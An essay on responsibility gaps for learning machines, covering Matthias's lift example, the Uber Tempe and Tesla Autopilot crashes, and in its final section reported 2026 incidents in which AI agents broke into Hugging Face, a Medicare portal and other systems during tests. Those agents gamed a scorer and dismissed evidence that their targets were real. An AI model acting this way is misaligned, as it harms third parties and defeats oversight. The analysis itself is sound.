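This is right about small mistakes, but the designer can still choose which mistakes to permit. In Wiener's terms, she can treat where the lifts wait as a preference and how hard the doors close as a constraint. She can also have the lifts try riskier strategies in a simulated building. So the need to experiment is a good excuse for an extra 20 seconds in the lobby, but a poor one for a half-hour wait on the 34th floor, unless no workable rule could have prevented it.

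### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Many of Matthias's critics think he moves too quickly from "nobody could predict this" to "nobody is responsible". *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares the user of an autonomous machine to an officer who gives a child soldier a weapon. If the child kills civilians, most of us would blame the officer because he knew what might happen, even though he could not control what the child did.

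The lift manufacturer is in a similar but much milder position. He cannot say who will be stranded, but a long wait is the most obvious harm a lift can do. Matthias saw part of this. In one footnote he grants that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning in the manual. In another footnote he considers whether statistics would help, such as a finding that 97 per cent of lifts work within 1 per cent of their best performance, but answers that such figures do not guarantee against errors.

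That is true, but people can be responsible for taking a risk without a guarantee of the outcome. A drug company cannot tell which patients will react badly to a medicine, but it still has to estimate how many will, print the figure in the leaflet and decide whether the drug is fit to sell. A manual for a learning lift could give the same sort of information, and an operator who read it would know what risk she was accepting. Step 5 of the argument is therefore too strict in requiring the manual to specify exactly what the machine will do.

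Matthias's argument still works for kinds of harm that nobody could have imagined. Suppose the lifts learned to stop with a jolt because frail passengers then took the stairs and everyone else had a shorter wait. The engineer who built the first learning lift might have a fair excuse for not thinking of this, but the engineer who builds the next one does not, so this kind of responsibility gap tends to close as people learn from accidents.

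### Four gaps instead of one

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) think Matthias described only one of four gaps. His is the gap in culpability, their word for blameworthiness. They add a gap in moral accountability, which arises when people can no longer explain to one another what they did and why. The manager of the office tower would face this gap if the executive asked why no lift had come and the manager had no way of finding out.

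Public accountability is the duty of officials to explain themselves to the public. If the tower were a public hospital and a private company kept the lifts' software secret, patients might never get the explanation the hospital owed them. The remaining gap concerns active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. It arises when people do not realise they have this duty, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. One example is an engineer who thinks only about average waiting times and considers the unlucky passenger somebody else's problem.

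The division is useful because the gaps need different remedies. A record of every decision the lifts made would let the manager explain the wait, even if nobody deserved blame for it. But it would not have helped the executive at the time. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against expecting too much from explainable software, since people may understand a machine's behaviour only after the harm is done. They also point out that gaps in culpability are older than learning machines, because large bureaucracies produce them too. Their remedy is meaningful human control, a standard from the debate about autonomous weapons.

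### Is there a gap in blame at all?

Some philosophers deny that the gap exists. One is Daniel Tigard, who argues, according to Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke's *Responsibility Before Freedom* (2023), that our ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. In the office tower, the executive would complain, the manager would apologise and the manufacturer would adjust the lifts. This seems adequate for a missed meeting, provided somebody can find out what went wrong.

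Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further and call the idea of a responsibility gap incoherent. If somebody was at fault for the half-hour wait, we can blame that person; if nobody was, the wait was an accident, and it is hard to see what blame is missing. They prefer to speak of control gaps, which arise when an agent has less control than morality requires. They suggest four ways to close them: making the machine a moral agent, giving people meaningful control over it, safety engineering and social control. For the lift, a five-minute rule is safety engineering.

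As Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke describe the view, society tolerates a certain amount of risk, and harm from a machine whose risk stays below that level is an accident for which nobody is responsible. Suppose people would tolerate one half-hour wait in a million journeys. If the lifts cause one in two million, the executive was unlucky, but if they cause one in 10,000, someone should explain why the lifts are still running. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than his colleagues is still responsible when he does something wrong. But a lift, unlike an employee, cannot do wrong. Only the people who built and ran it might have done so, and a large part of what we ask of them is to keep the risk low.

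Who sets the tolerable level of risk matters a good deal. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare robots to bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and they would make the tolerated risk as low as is technologically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this leaves too much to the engineers, who may honestly believe they did all that could be expected. Courts have become less willing to let doctors alone decide what counts as medical negligence, and the same caution seems wise here. The manufacturer knows what a five-minute rule would cost, but the people who wait for the lifts should have a say in whether it is worth it.

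### Would a gap matter?

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke also report that Peter Königs doubts a responsibility gap would matter morally even if one existed. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives two reasons for this doubt. We blame and punish people partly to prevent the same harm from recurring, but a technician may be able to prevent it by changing the machine. Punishment also affirms that the victim matters, but a funeral, for example, can do that too. The executive might likewise be satisfied with an apology and a new setting for the lifts.

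The point about prevention has a weakness, since a technician repairs the lifts only after they have stranded someone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the more easily people can avoid blame, the less reason they have to take care. A manufacturer who expects blame for long waits will probably think of the five-minute rule before installing anything. But this supports blaming people for harms they could have foreseen. If nobody could have foreseen a harm, the prospect of blame would not have made anyone more careful, so the argument does not show that we lose much when there is a genuine responsibility gap.

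John Danaher's worry about retribution is harder to dismiss. He thinks people will want to punish somebody for the harm robots do, even when nobody deserves it, and so risk punishing a scapegoat. An angry executive might shout at the receptionist, which is unpleasant but soon over. But if a robot badly injured a child, the parents might want someone to go to prison, and a prosecutor might respond by charging whoever had switched the robot on.

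### Taking responsibility without fault

Even when nobody is at fault, somebody might volunteer to take responsibility. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke describe a proposal by Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, under which a person in high office accepts "blank check" liability for whatever a machine does, and they call this scapegoating. Maximilian Kiener has made a milder proposal, that people can make themselves answerable for the harm an AI does by saying so, even after the event. Trystan Goetze thinks designers are morally entangled with the machines they make. In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) classify Goetze's proposal as vicarious responsibility, in which one party answers for what another has done.

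Parents do something like this when their small child breaks a neighbour's window. They apologise and offer to pay, though they may have done nothing wrong. The lift manufacturer could likewise write to the executive, promising to find out what happened and tell him. That would be decent and would deal with the gap in answerability. But it would not make the manufacturer blameworthy, because offering to accept resentment is not enough to make someone deserve it.

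Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke's own solution is to make the user answer for what the machine does. They argue that only those who can respect other people's rights, and can be blamed when they don't, have a right to act freely. A machine has no such right, so it acts on one that its user lends it. For the lift, the user is presumably the owner of the building, not the man who pressed the button. They expect this to encourage companies to make safer machines, since customers would demand them.

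That may be a good way to decide who pays. But Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke mean it to cover blame and punishment as well, and the owner usually knows far less about the lifts than the manufacturer does. If she chose them carefully, read the manual and had them serviced, it would be unfair to blame her for a wait she could not have foreseen, which is the kind of injustice Matthias objected to.

### A theorem about accountability

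Tibebu and Shemtaga claim to have proved that responsibility cannot always be assigned to someone. They model groups of people and AI agents who influence one another. The proof requires a feedback loop that includes both people and AI agents, as when a doctor acts on a program's advice and her notes then go back into the program. It also assumes that each AI acts partly as people would want and partly on a policy of its own, that the loop settles into a stable pattern, and that the people who can foresee an outcome are the same people who can affect it.

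They set four requirements for dividing responsibility. Only those who affected the outcome may have a share. No one's share may exceed the probability with which she could foresee the outcome. At least one share must be more than trivial, and the shares must add up to 1.

Let *a* be the autonomy of the least autonomous AI in the loop, on a scale from 0 to 1. (Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve by how far its beliefs are independent of hers.) They argue that nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability greater than 1 − *a*. If the loop has *n* members, their shares add up to at most *n* × (1 − *a*). Since the shares must add up to 1, no proper division exists when

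*a* > 1 − 1/*n*

With three members, the threshold is about 0.67. If *a* is 0.7, the members' shares add up to at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

Neither of their two examples of looping systems reaches the threshold of 0.67. Their imaginary hospital scores 0.175 and their imaginary trading firm scores 0.621, and the firm passes the threshold only when they increase the autonomy of its trading agents. They also ran the model on 3,000 randomly generated groups, but they say this tests whether the theory is consistent, not whether it fits real systems.

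There are good reasons to doubt that it does. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger, who dies. He could foresee the death with a probability of one in six. Under the second requirement, his share of the responsibility is at most a sixth and the rest belongs to nobody, even though no AI was involved. Yet he is entirely to blame. The requirement that shares add up to 1 is no more plausible. The example of the two careless guards showed that blame is not a fixed sum, and when lightning strikes a house, there may be no blame to share.

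The model fits the office tower badly too. The lifts and the passengers form a loop because each responds to the other, but the manufacturer is outside it. The theorem assigns no share of responsibility to anyone outside the loop, on the ground that they do not affect what emerges inside, yet the manufacturer decided how the lifts would learn. The limit on foresight is also doubtful for broad kinds of harm. The owner may be almost certain that somebody will have a very long wait this year, even if she cannot predict any single decision the lifts will make.

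Another formal result is more encouraging. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) imagine two factories on a river, each with 20 kilograms of a pollutant. Fifteen kilograms is enough to kill the fish. Factory A decides first whether to dump its pollutant, and factory B knows what A decided. Jiang and Naumov count a factory as responsible only if it could have guaranteed that the fish survived, whatever the other did. If A dumps, neither factory is responsible, because B can no longer save the fish and A could not have stopped B from killing them. But A could have prevented this gap by holding back, since B alone would then have been responsible for any deaths. Jiang and Naumov call A's responsibility for the gap second-order responsibility. They prove that when several parties each act once, in turn, and break a rule, somebody is always responsible at some order.

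Their definition leaves out what the parties knew, so it cannot settle who is to blame. It still helps us think about the lift manufacturer. He may be unable to guarantee that nobody waits for half an hour, but he can decide whether to set limits and keep records. If he does neither, and as a result nobody can answer for the wait, he is responsible for that gap.

### Who pays under European law

Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together and thought both failed when nobody had control. This makes the legal problem look harder than it is, because a legislature can impose strict liability.

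The European Union's new Product Liability Directive does this for products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a court has to consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale. The manufacturer of the galloping robot dog therefore cannot avoid liability just by pointing out that the dog learned to gallop in the customer's flat.

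The executive would get nothing under the directive, because it covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not a purely financial loss such as a missed deal. He would have to rely on a contract or another law. In countries that keep the defence, a manufacturer can also avoid paying if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, so victims may still have to bear the loss from some unforeseeable harms.

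Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that deciding who pays does not decide who is responsible. A rich company may be able to pay compensation without changing its ways, and under such a law it pays nothing for risky conduct that has not yet hurt anyone. Suppose two companies each sell a defective robot dog that breaks a child's arm, and each pays the child's family €20,000. The first company had limited its dog's speed and tested it thoroughly, but the tests missed a rare fault. The second had ignored an engineer's warning that its dog might learn to gallop. Only the second company deserves much blame, but the families receive the same amount, and neither can tell from the payment whether its company had been careful.

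## Crashes of self-driving cars: dividing blame between driver and manufacturer

Matthias made up his examples of the lift and the galloping dog. Fourteen years later, on the evening of 18 March 2018, a real adaptive machine, one of Uber's self-driving test cars, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg at 39 miles an hour as she pushed her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. In the driver's seat was Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to take over if the car made a mistake. Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (Fortune, 2019), and prosecutors charged Vasquez.

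### What the car detected

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, studied the car's recordings. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her, from about 350 feet away. It tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

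| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and unknown object | alternately standing still and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | riding along the next lane |
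| 1.5 | unknown object | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The program normally used an object's past positions to predict its path. But whenever its classification of Herzberg changed, it discarded those positions and treated her as a new object. Suppose something is 12 feet to the left of a car's path and a second later is 8 feet to the left. It is approaching at 4 feet a second, so it will be in the way in two more seconds. Without the first measurement, there is no way to tell whether it is moving. Uber's program usually treated such an object as stationary. When a classification lasted a little longer, the program predicted that Herzberg would travel along her lane, as cars and bicycles generally do.

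Classifying her as a pedestrian would not have been enough for the program to predict her path, because its engineers had not included crossing the road between crosswalks among the goals it assigned to pedestrians. It would also have had to keep classifying her as a pedestrian long enough to measure her movement.

The wrong classifications fit Matthias's description of a learning machine fairly well. Systems like Uber's rely on machine learning, and probably nobody could have predicted that this one would classify a woman with a bicycle as a car, then as an unknown object, and then as a bicycle. But people had designed the program to discard an object's tracking history whenever its classification changed. An engineer who asked what the car would do if the classification kept changing might have found this problem without predicting any particular misclassification. After the crash, Uber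 changed the rule and also made the software allow for pedestrians who cross between crosswalks. In Uber's simulation, the new software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

### Why it did not brake

The program detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second, as its designers had intended. They worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently. They therefore had the program wait whenever avoiding a collision would require slowing by more than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. The pause gave the program time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but she received no signal that it had begun.

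If the car could still avoid the collision after the pause without exceeding these limits, it would brake. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, because the designers had not allowed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. In Tempe the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

Removing the pause alone would not have saved her. Under the second limit, a car that was not yet braking needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking, and only 1.2 seconds remained. The car would have had to recognise the danger earlier or brake harder.

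The Volvo that Uber had modified came with its own automatic emergency brake, which could detect pedestrians but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 slight variations of Herzberg's walk. Its emergency brake prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an obvious interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the situation on a closed course with a moving dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

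After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking command should take priority. The technical problem was therefore real, but Uber could have solved it before putting the car on a public road. It relied on Vasquez instead, much as the maker of the Therac-25 had relied on software in place of interlocks.

### The operator and the company

Vasquez had been on public roads for 39 minutes. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving, she spent almost 11 minutes (34 per cent) looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about a second before it, and began to steer away 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

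Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and the NTSB concluded that she had been watching it. Her lawyers disagreed, saying that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work phone on her knee, which displayed a messaging program used by Uber employees, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). She herself had told the NTSB that she was using the tablet through which operators reported problems with the car, but the tablet's records did not support this.

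An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, when Herzberg was in plain view under the streetlights. The NTSB calculated that an operator who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve could have stopped in time. So Vasquez had an opportunity to prevent the harm, unlike the technician who steered Matthias's rover.

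Uber also had plenty of opportunities to foresee that pedestrians might cross outside crosswalks. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Its operators said they routinely met pedestrians crossing between crosswalks, and Uber trained them for this with motorised dummies.

 The company had prepared its operators for a danger that it had not prepared the program to expect.

Uber also knew that operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash. About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped sending two people out in each car. The second person had mostly taken notes on a laptop, but even a colleague who looked away half the time,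 independently of Vasquez, would have reduced the share of the trip in which nobody was watching the road from 34 per cent to 17.

Herzberg also took a risk by crossing in front of an approaching car, near signs directing pedestrians to the crosswalk, and she had methamphetamine in her blood. But the median had a brick pattern that looked like a path, which the city later replaced with rocks. Arizona law also requires drivers to take care not to hit pedestrians anywhere on the road, so her mistake did not release Vasquez or Uber from their duties.

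### Who was charged

The local prosecutor had worked with Uber before, so he passed the decision about the company to Sheila Polk, the attorney of a neighbouring county. Polk (2019) wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She gave no reasons and recommended that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide.

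On 28 July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on supervised probation for three years and required her to pay restitution for the victims' economic losses. The court left open whether the offence would count as a felony or a misdemeanour. One of her lawyers argued at the hearing that Uber should share the blame, because a crash was bound to happen with only one employee in the car. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road, as NHPR reported.

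Both could be right. Polk's decision means only that she saw no crime she could charge Uber with, and a company can be careless without committing a crime. Uber knew that pedestrians crossed between crosswalks and that operators looked at their phones, and it could have kept the second operator or checked the recordings. This knowledge and control are enough to make the company, or the managers who made these decisions, blameworthy for Herzberg's death.

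### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car crumples in a crash so that the people inside don't take the full force. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operators of automated systems can protect the system in a similar way, because when it fails, people wrongly blame a human who had little control over it. She writes that the moral crumple zone "protects the integrity of the technological system" to the detriment of the nearest operator. The journalist John Naughton quotes this passage on his blog, Memex, in connection with the Uber crash. Elish's other examples include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of an Air France airliner.

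Much of this fits the crash in Tempe. Uber's designers decided that the car would not brake hard in an emergency and left the emergency to Vasquez, and she was the only person convicted. They also gave her a job that people do badly. People who supervise an automatic system gradually stop checking it, and the more rarely it fails, the less likely they are to notice when it does. Psychologists call this automation complacency. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anybody to respond instantly when such a car endangers someone.

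The answer is surely no, but Vasquez did not need to respond instantly. If she had been watching the road, as she had agreed to do, she would have had between two and four seconds. If the NTSB is right about the phone, her attention did more than drift. Complacency may explain why an operator stares at the road without taking it in, but it is a weaker excuse for playing a television show, particularly in a company that dismissed people for using their phones. True Story Award's *I'm the Operator*, a magazine profile of Vasquez, mentions that she had driven out of the garage past a poster warning against phone use.

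The inattentive supervisor is therefore still at fault. Elish's idea applies to Vasquez only in part, because she had no control over how Uber designed the car but considerable control over whether Herzberg died. It would apply fully to an operator who had been watching properly and took over as soon as the alarm sounded, 0.2 seconds before the impact. Nobody could fairly blame that operator, and a prosecutor who charged her would be protecting the company.

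The NTSB does not assign blame, but it named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor safety practices as contributing factors. The website Visual Expert objects that this conclusion contradicts the board's own analysis, which had stressed how badly people supervise automation. The two are consistent, because a predictable lapse can still cause a death, and being predictable does not always excuse it. If a bank never counts its money, it can predict that some cashiers will steal. Those cashiers are still to blame, but so is the bank. Similarly, psychologists knew that people who supervise automation become complacent, which reduces Vasquez's blame somewhat and increases Uber's a good deal, because Uber had chosen to depend on her attention.

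### A jury divides the fault

Drivers of ordinary cars with assisted driving are in a similar position, except that they are customers and don't get three weeks of training. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He was looking for his phone, which had fallen to the floor, according to DW. The car hit Naibel Benavides, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing at the side of the road. Benavides died and Angulo was gravely injured. Axios' *Tesla ordered to pay millions over deadly Autopilot crash* (2025) reported that a jury found Tesla partly liable in August 2025, the first such finding over the misuse of Autopilot.

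The plaintiffs' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, said that Tesla had designed Autopilot only for roads with controlled access, such as motorways, but had chosen not to stop drivers from using it elsewhere. He also said that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had publicly claimed that Autopilot drove better than humans. Tesla replied that the plaintiffs had invented a story that blamed the car when the driver had "admitted and accepted responsibility" from the first day (Michigan Public, 2025).

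McGee's admission that he was looking for his phone is good evidence that he was careless, but Tesla may still have been careless to let him use Autopilot on that road. The company could hardly claim that it couldn't have foreseen inattention. After a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the NTSB had cited the driver's inattention and overreliance on automation, and had asked six manufacturers to develop better ways of detecting when drivers stopped paying attention.

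The jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). It set compensation at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages, which a court awards to punish a defendant. Tesla's bill was therefore

0.33 × $129 million + $200 million = $242.6 million

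The other $86 million or so of compensation was McGee's share, which Tesla did not have to pay. Tesla therefore owed nearly three-quarters of the $329 million total, though it had only a third of the responsibility. In the same month, Marquette University Law School cautioned that an appeal might reduce or overturn the verdict.

The punitive damages are a better guide to blame than the compensation, because only they depend on how badly the defendant behaved. Tesla's conduct during the case may not have helped it. Michigan Public reported that the plaintiffs hired a forensic expert, who showed that Tesla had held crucial data about the crash all along, despite repeatedly denying it.

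The percentages are misleading as a measure of blame because they have to add up to 100. Suppose McGee had been drunk as well as distracted, and the jury had raised his share to 80 per cent. Tesla's share would have fallen to 20 per cent, and its part of the compensation from $42.6 million to $25.8 million, although its car and its decisions would have been the same. Percentages would be misleading for the two careless guards for the same reason. A jury still needs some such division to decide who pays what.

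### Whom people blame in experiments

In Tempe and Key Largo, both the car and the person who should have corrected it failed. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues studied how people judge such cases. Participants read about imaginary crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. The primary driver steered, the secondary driver could override the primary, and the researchers varied which was a human and which a machine.

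In some of the stories, the primary driver was on a safe course until the secondary driver took over and hit the pedestrian. Only the secondary driver had made a mistake, and participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. In other stories, the primary driver headed for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to step in, much as in Tempe. Both had made a mistake, and when one was a human and the other a machine, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might react too weakly to faults in automated cars, and that national safety rules might therefore be better than leaving the standards to the courts.

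The verdict against Tesla partly fits this pattern, since the jury assigned the driver the larger share of the blame. But the jury also awarded $200 million to punish the company, so its reaction to the manufacturer was not weak. One verdict cannot confirm or refute the experiment, especially since the jurors had heard evidence about a real company's decisions, while the participants had read a short story.

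In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart studied whether people blame the machine itself. Their 347 participants read about an AI system that risked poisoning people by using a new kind of fertiliser, and the system's sophistication varied between groups. Participants were willing to blame the system, especially if they thought it had known about the risk, and they were more likely to think so when it was more sophisticated. The results also suggested that a more sophisticated system drew some blame away from its human user. A company might be tempted to exploit this by exaggerating its product's intelligence, although Tesla did the opposite in court and blamed the driver.

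Findings like these help predict what juries and newspapers will do. They can also test Elish's claim that people tend to blame the nearest operator. But Elish also claims that the operator doesn't deserve so much blame, and no survey can establish that. If 80 people out of 100 blamed Vasquez more than Uber, we would still have to ask what Vasquez and Uber each knew and could have done, and the 80 might turn out to be right.

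Even the result that people blame machines less can be explained in two ways. Participants may be biased against human drivers, or they may have noticed that a car, unlike HAL, cannot deserve blame. In the second case they are right about the car, but they would be wrong to forget the people who designed it.

People's judgments of blame also depend on luck. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, Vasquez looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds, much longer than she did when Herzberg was crossing. The earlier look was probably more careless, but no one was in the way, and nobody would have blamed her for it if Herzberg had not died later that evening.

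## The 2026 break-ins by AI companies' own agents

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that AI agents had broken into other people's computers. These agents were models that carry out tasks by running commands and visiting websites with little supervision. After the crash in Tempe, Uber and its operator could each blame the other, but shifting blame was much harder in these cases because the company that had trained the agent was usually also running it.

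### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company left off the safeguards that protect its released models to measure what the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. But between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

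Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of these agents had tasks with no solution. The reason they gave most often for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They had misunderstood the scorer, and the attack did not improve their scores.

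Two days after OpenAI made this public, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems in six runs, the earliest in April. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the tests. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access. In one case Claude extracted several hundred rows of data from a real company's database. In another it published malicious code that 15 real systems then ran. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, from January, which its first search had missed. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

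In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending on 19 June, not taking a hacking test. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

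### What the companies accepted

OpenAI wrote that the attack on Hugging Face "should never have occurred" and called it a "warning shot". It blamed its training, which had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, and its decision not to monitor these tests as it monitored other work. It also pointed to previously unknown flaws in another company's software. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that some of the early signs of trouble "could have" led to an earlier response. In a shorter account published the same day, it wrote that they "should have", which comes close to admitting negligence.

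Anthropic at first described its break-ins as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the model. It blamed the open connection on a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and said both companies could have checked the connection and read the logs more thoroughly. But it added that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Anthropic thus accepted the whole duty to repair things without saying who was at fault. Irregular may well have been careless, but Anthropic chose the firm, supplied models without their usual safeguards and could have tested the connection itself.

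Anthropic had at first taken Claude's written reasoning, which repeatedly called the internet a simulation, as evidence of what Claude believed. By September it had changed its mind, and wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims". Further experiments suggested that Claude tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task.

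The companies also differed in how quickly they told the people they had harmed.

| | Hugging Face | Three organisations | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| First break-in | 11 July | April | 19 June |
| Company identified it | 20 July | 24 July | by 12 August |
| Company sent word | 20 July | 27 July | 10 September |
| Delay in sending word | none | 3 days | at least 29 days |

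The delay over Medicare is the hardest to excuse. A company may have trouble finding one break-in among billions of records, but once it has found it, the machine's adaptiveness does not explain a delay in reporting it. OpenAI sent an email to an address for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it until the next day. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met the deputy prime minister about a week before the government received formal notice. If Altman knew about the breach by then, he could easily have mentioned it.

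Both companies paused some of their work and changed their rules. OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring of its most capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to check before every test that the environment is sealed. It also asks them to stop telling the model "You do not have internet access" and instead say "You should not access the internet", an instruction that still applies if somebody has left the connection open.

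### Parliament, police and prosecutors

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before an Australian parliamentary committee and apologised for the Medicare breach (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). The company admitted that its initial responses "fell short" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). It had said elsewhere that the model "took actions that we had not authorised it to take" (quoted in Edison, *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable*). That is probably true, but OpenAI had sent the agent out without the usual safeguards. California's law against blaming the AI would stop a company from using the machine's autonomy as a defence in a civil case.

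HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current Australian law. The federal police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime, and OpenAI is not expected to face a penalty. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including compulsory reporting of such incidents within a fixed time. It will consider a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. The offence would apply to a company that had not taken reasonable measures, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded". The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027.

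Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, though that does not rule out carelessness.

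Casar (2026), a member of Congress, wrote to Anthropic on 2 September that its answers to his earlier questions were insufficient. He still wanted to know whether anyone had warned the company, and whether anyone there or at Irregular had noticed anything odd before the review began. He also observed that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the break-ins.

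### Where the agents' aims came from

Much of the attack on Hugging Face fits Samuel's view that a machine's intentions come from its programmer. OpenAI gave the agents the goal of passing a test, and they broke into Hugging Face to try to pass it.

OpenAI's training also helps to explain why they cheated. In one exercise an agent had to recreate a piece of software. It found a flaw that let it copy the original, and it received a high reward. A simple calculation shows why this is a problem. Suppose a task is impossible to solve honestly, cheating works one time in 50, and a pass earns 1 point. The average rewards are

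honest attempt: 0 × 1 = 0
cheating: 0.02 × 1 = 0.02

Over many such tasks, training will favour cheating, although nobody asked for it. If the grader also gave 0.1 for reporting that the task was impossible, the honest report would score higher. OpenAI says it is now adding graders that reward models for identifying broken tasks or stopping safely. Before the attack, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

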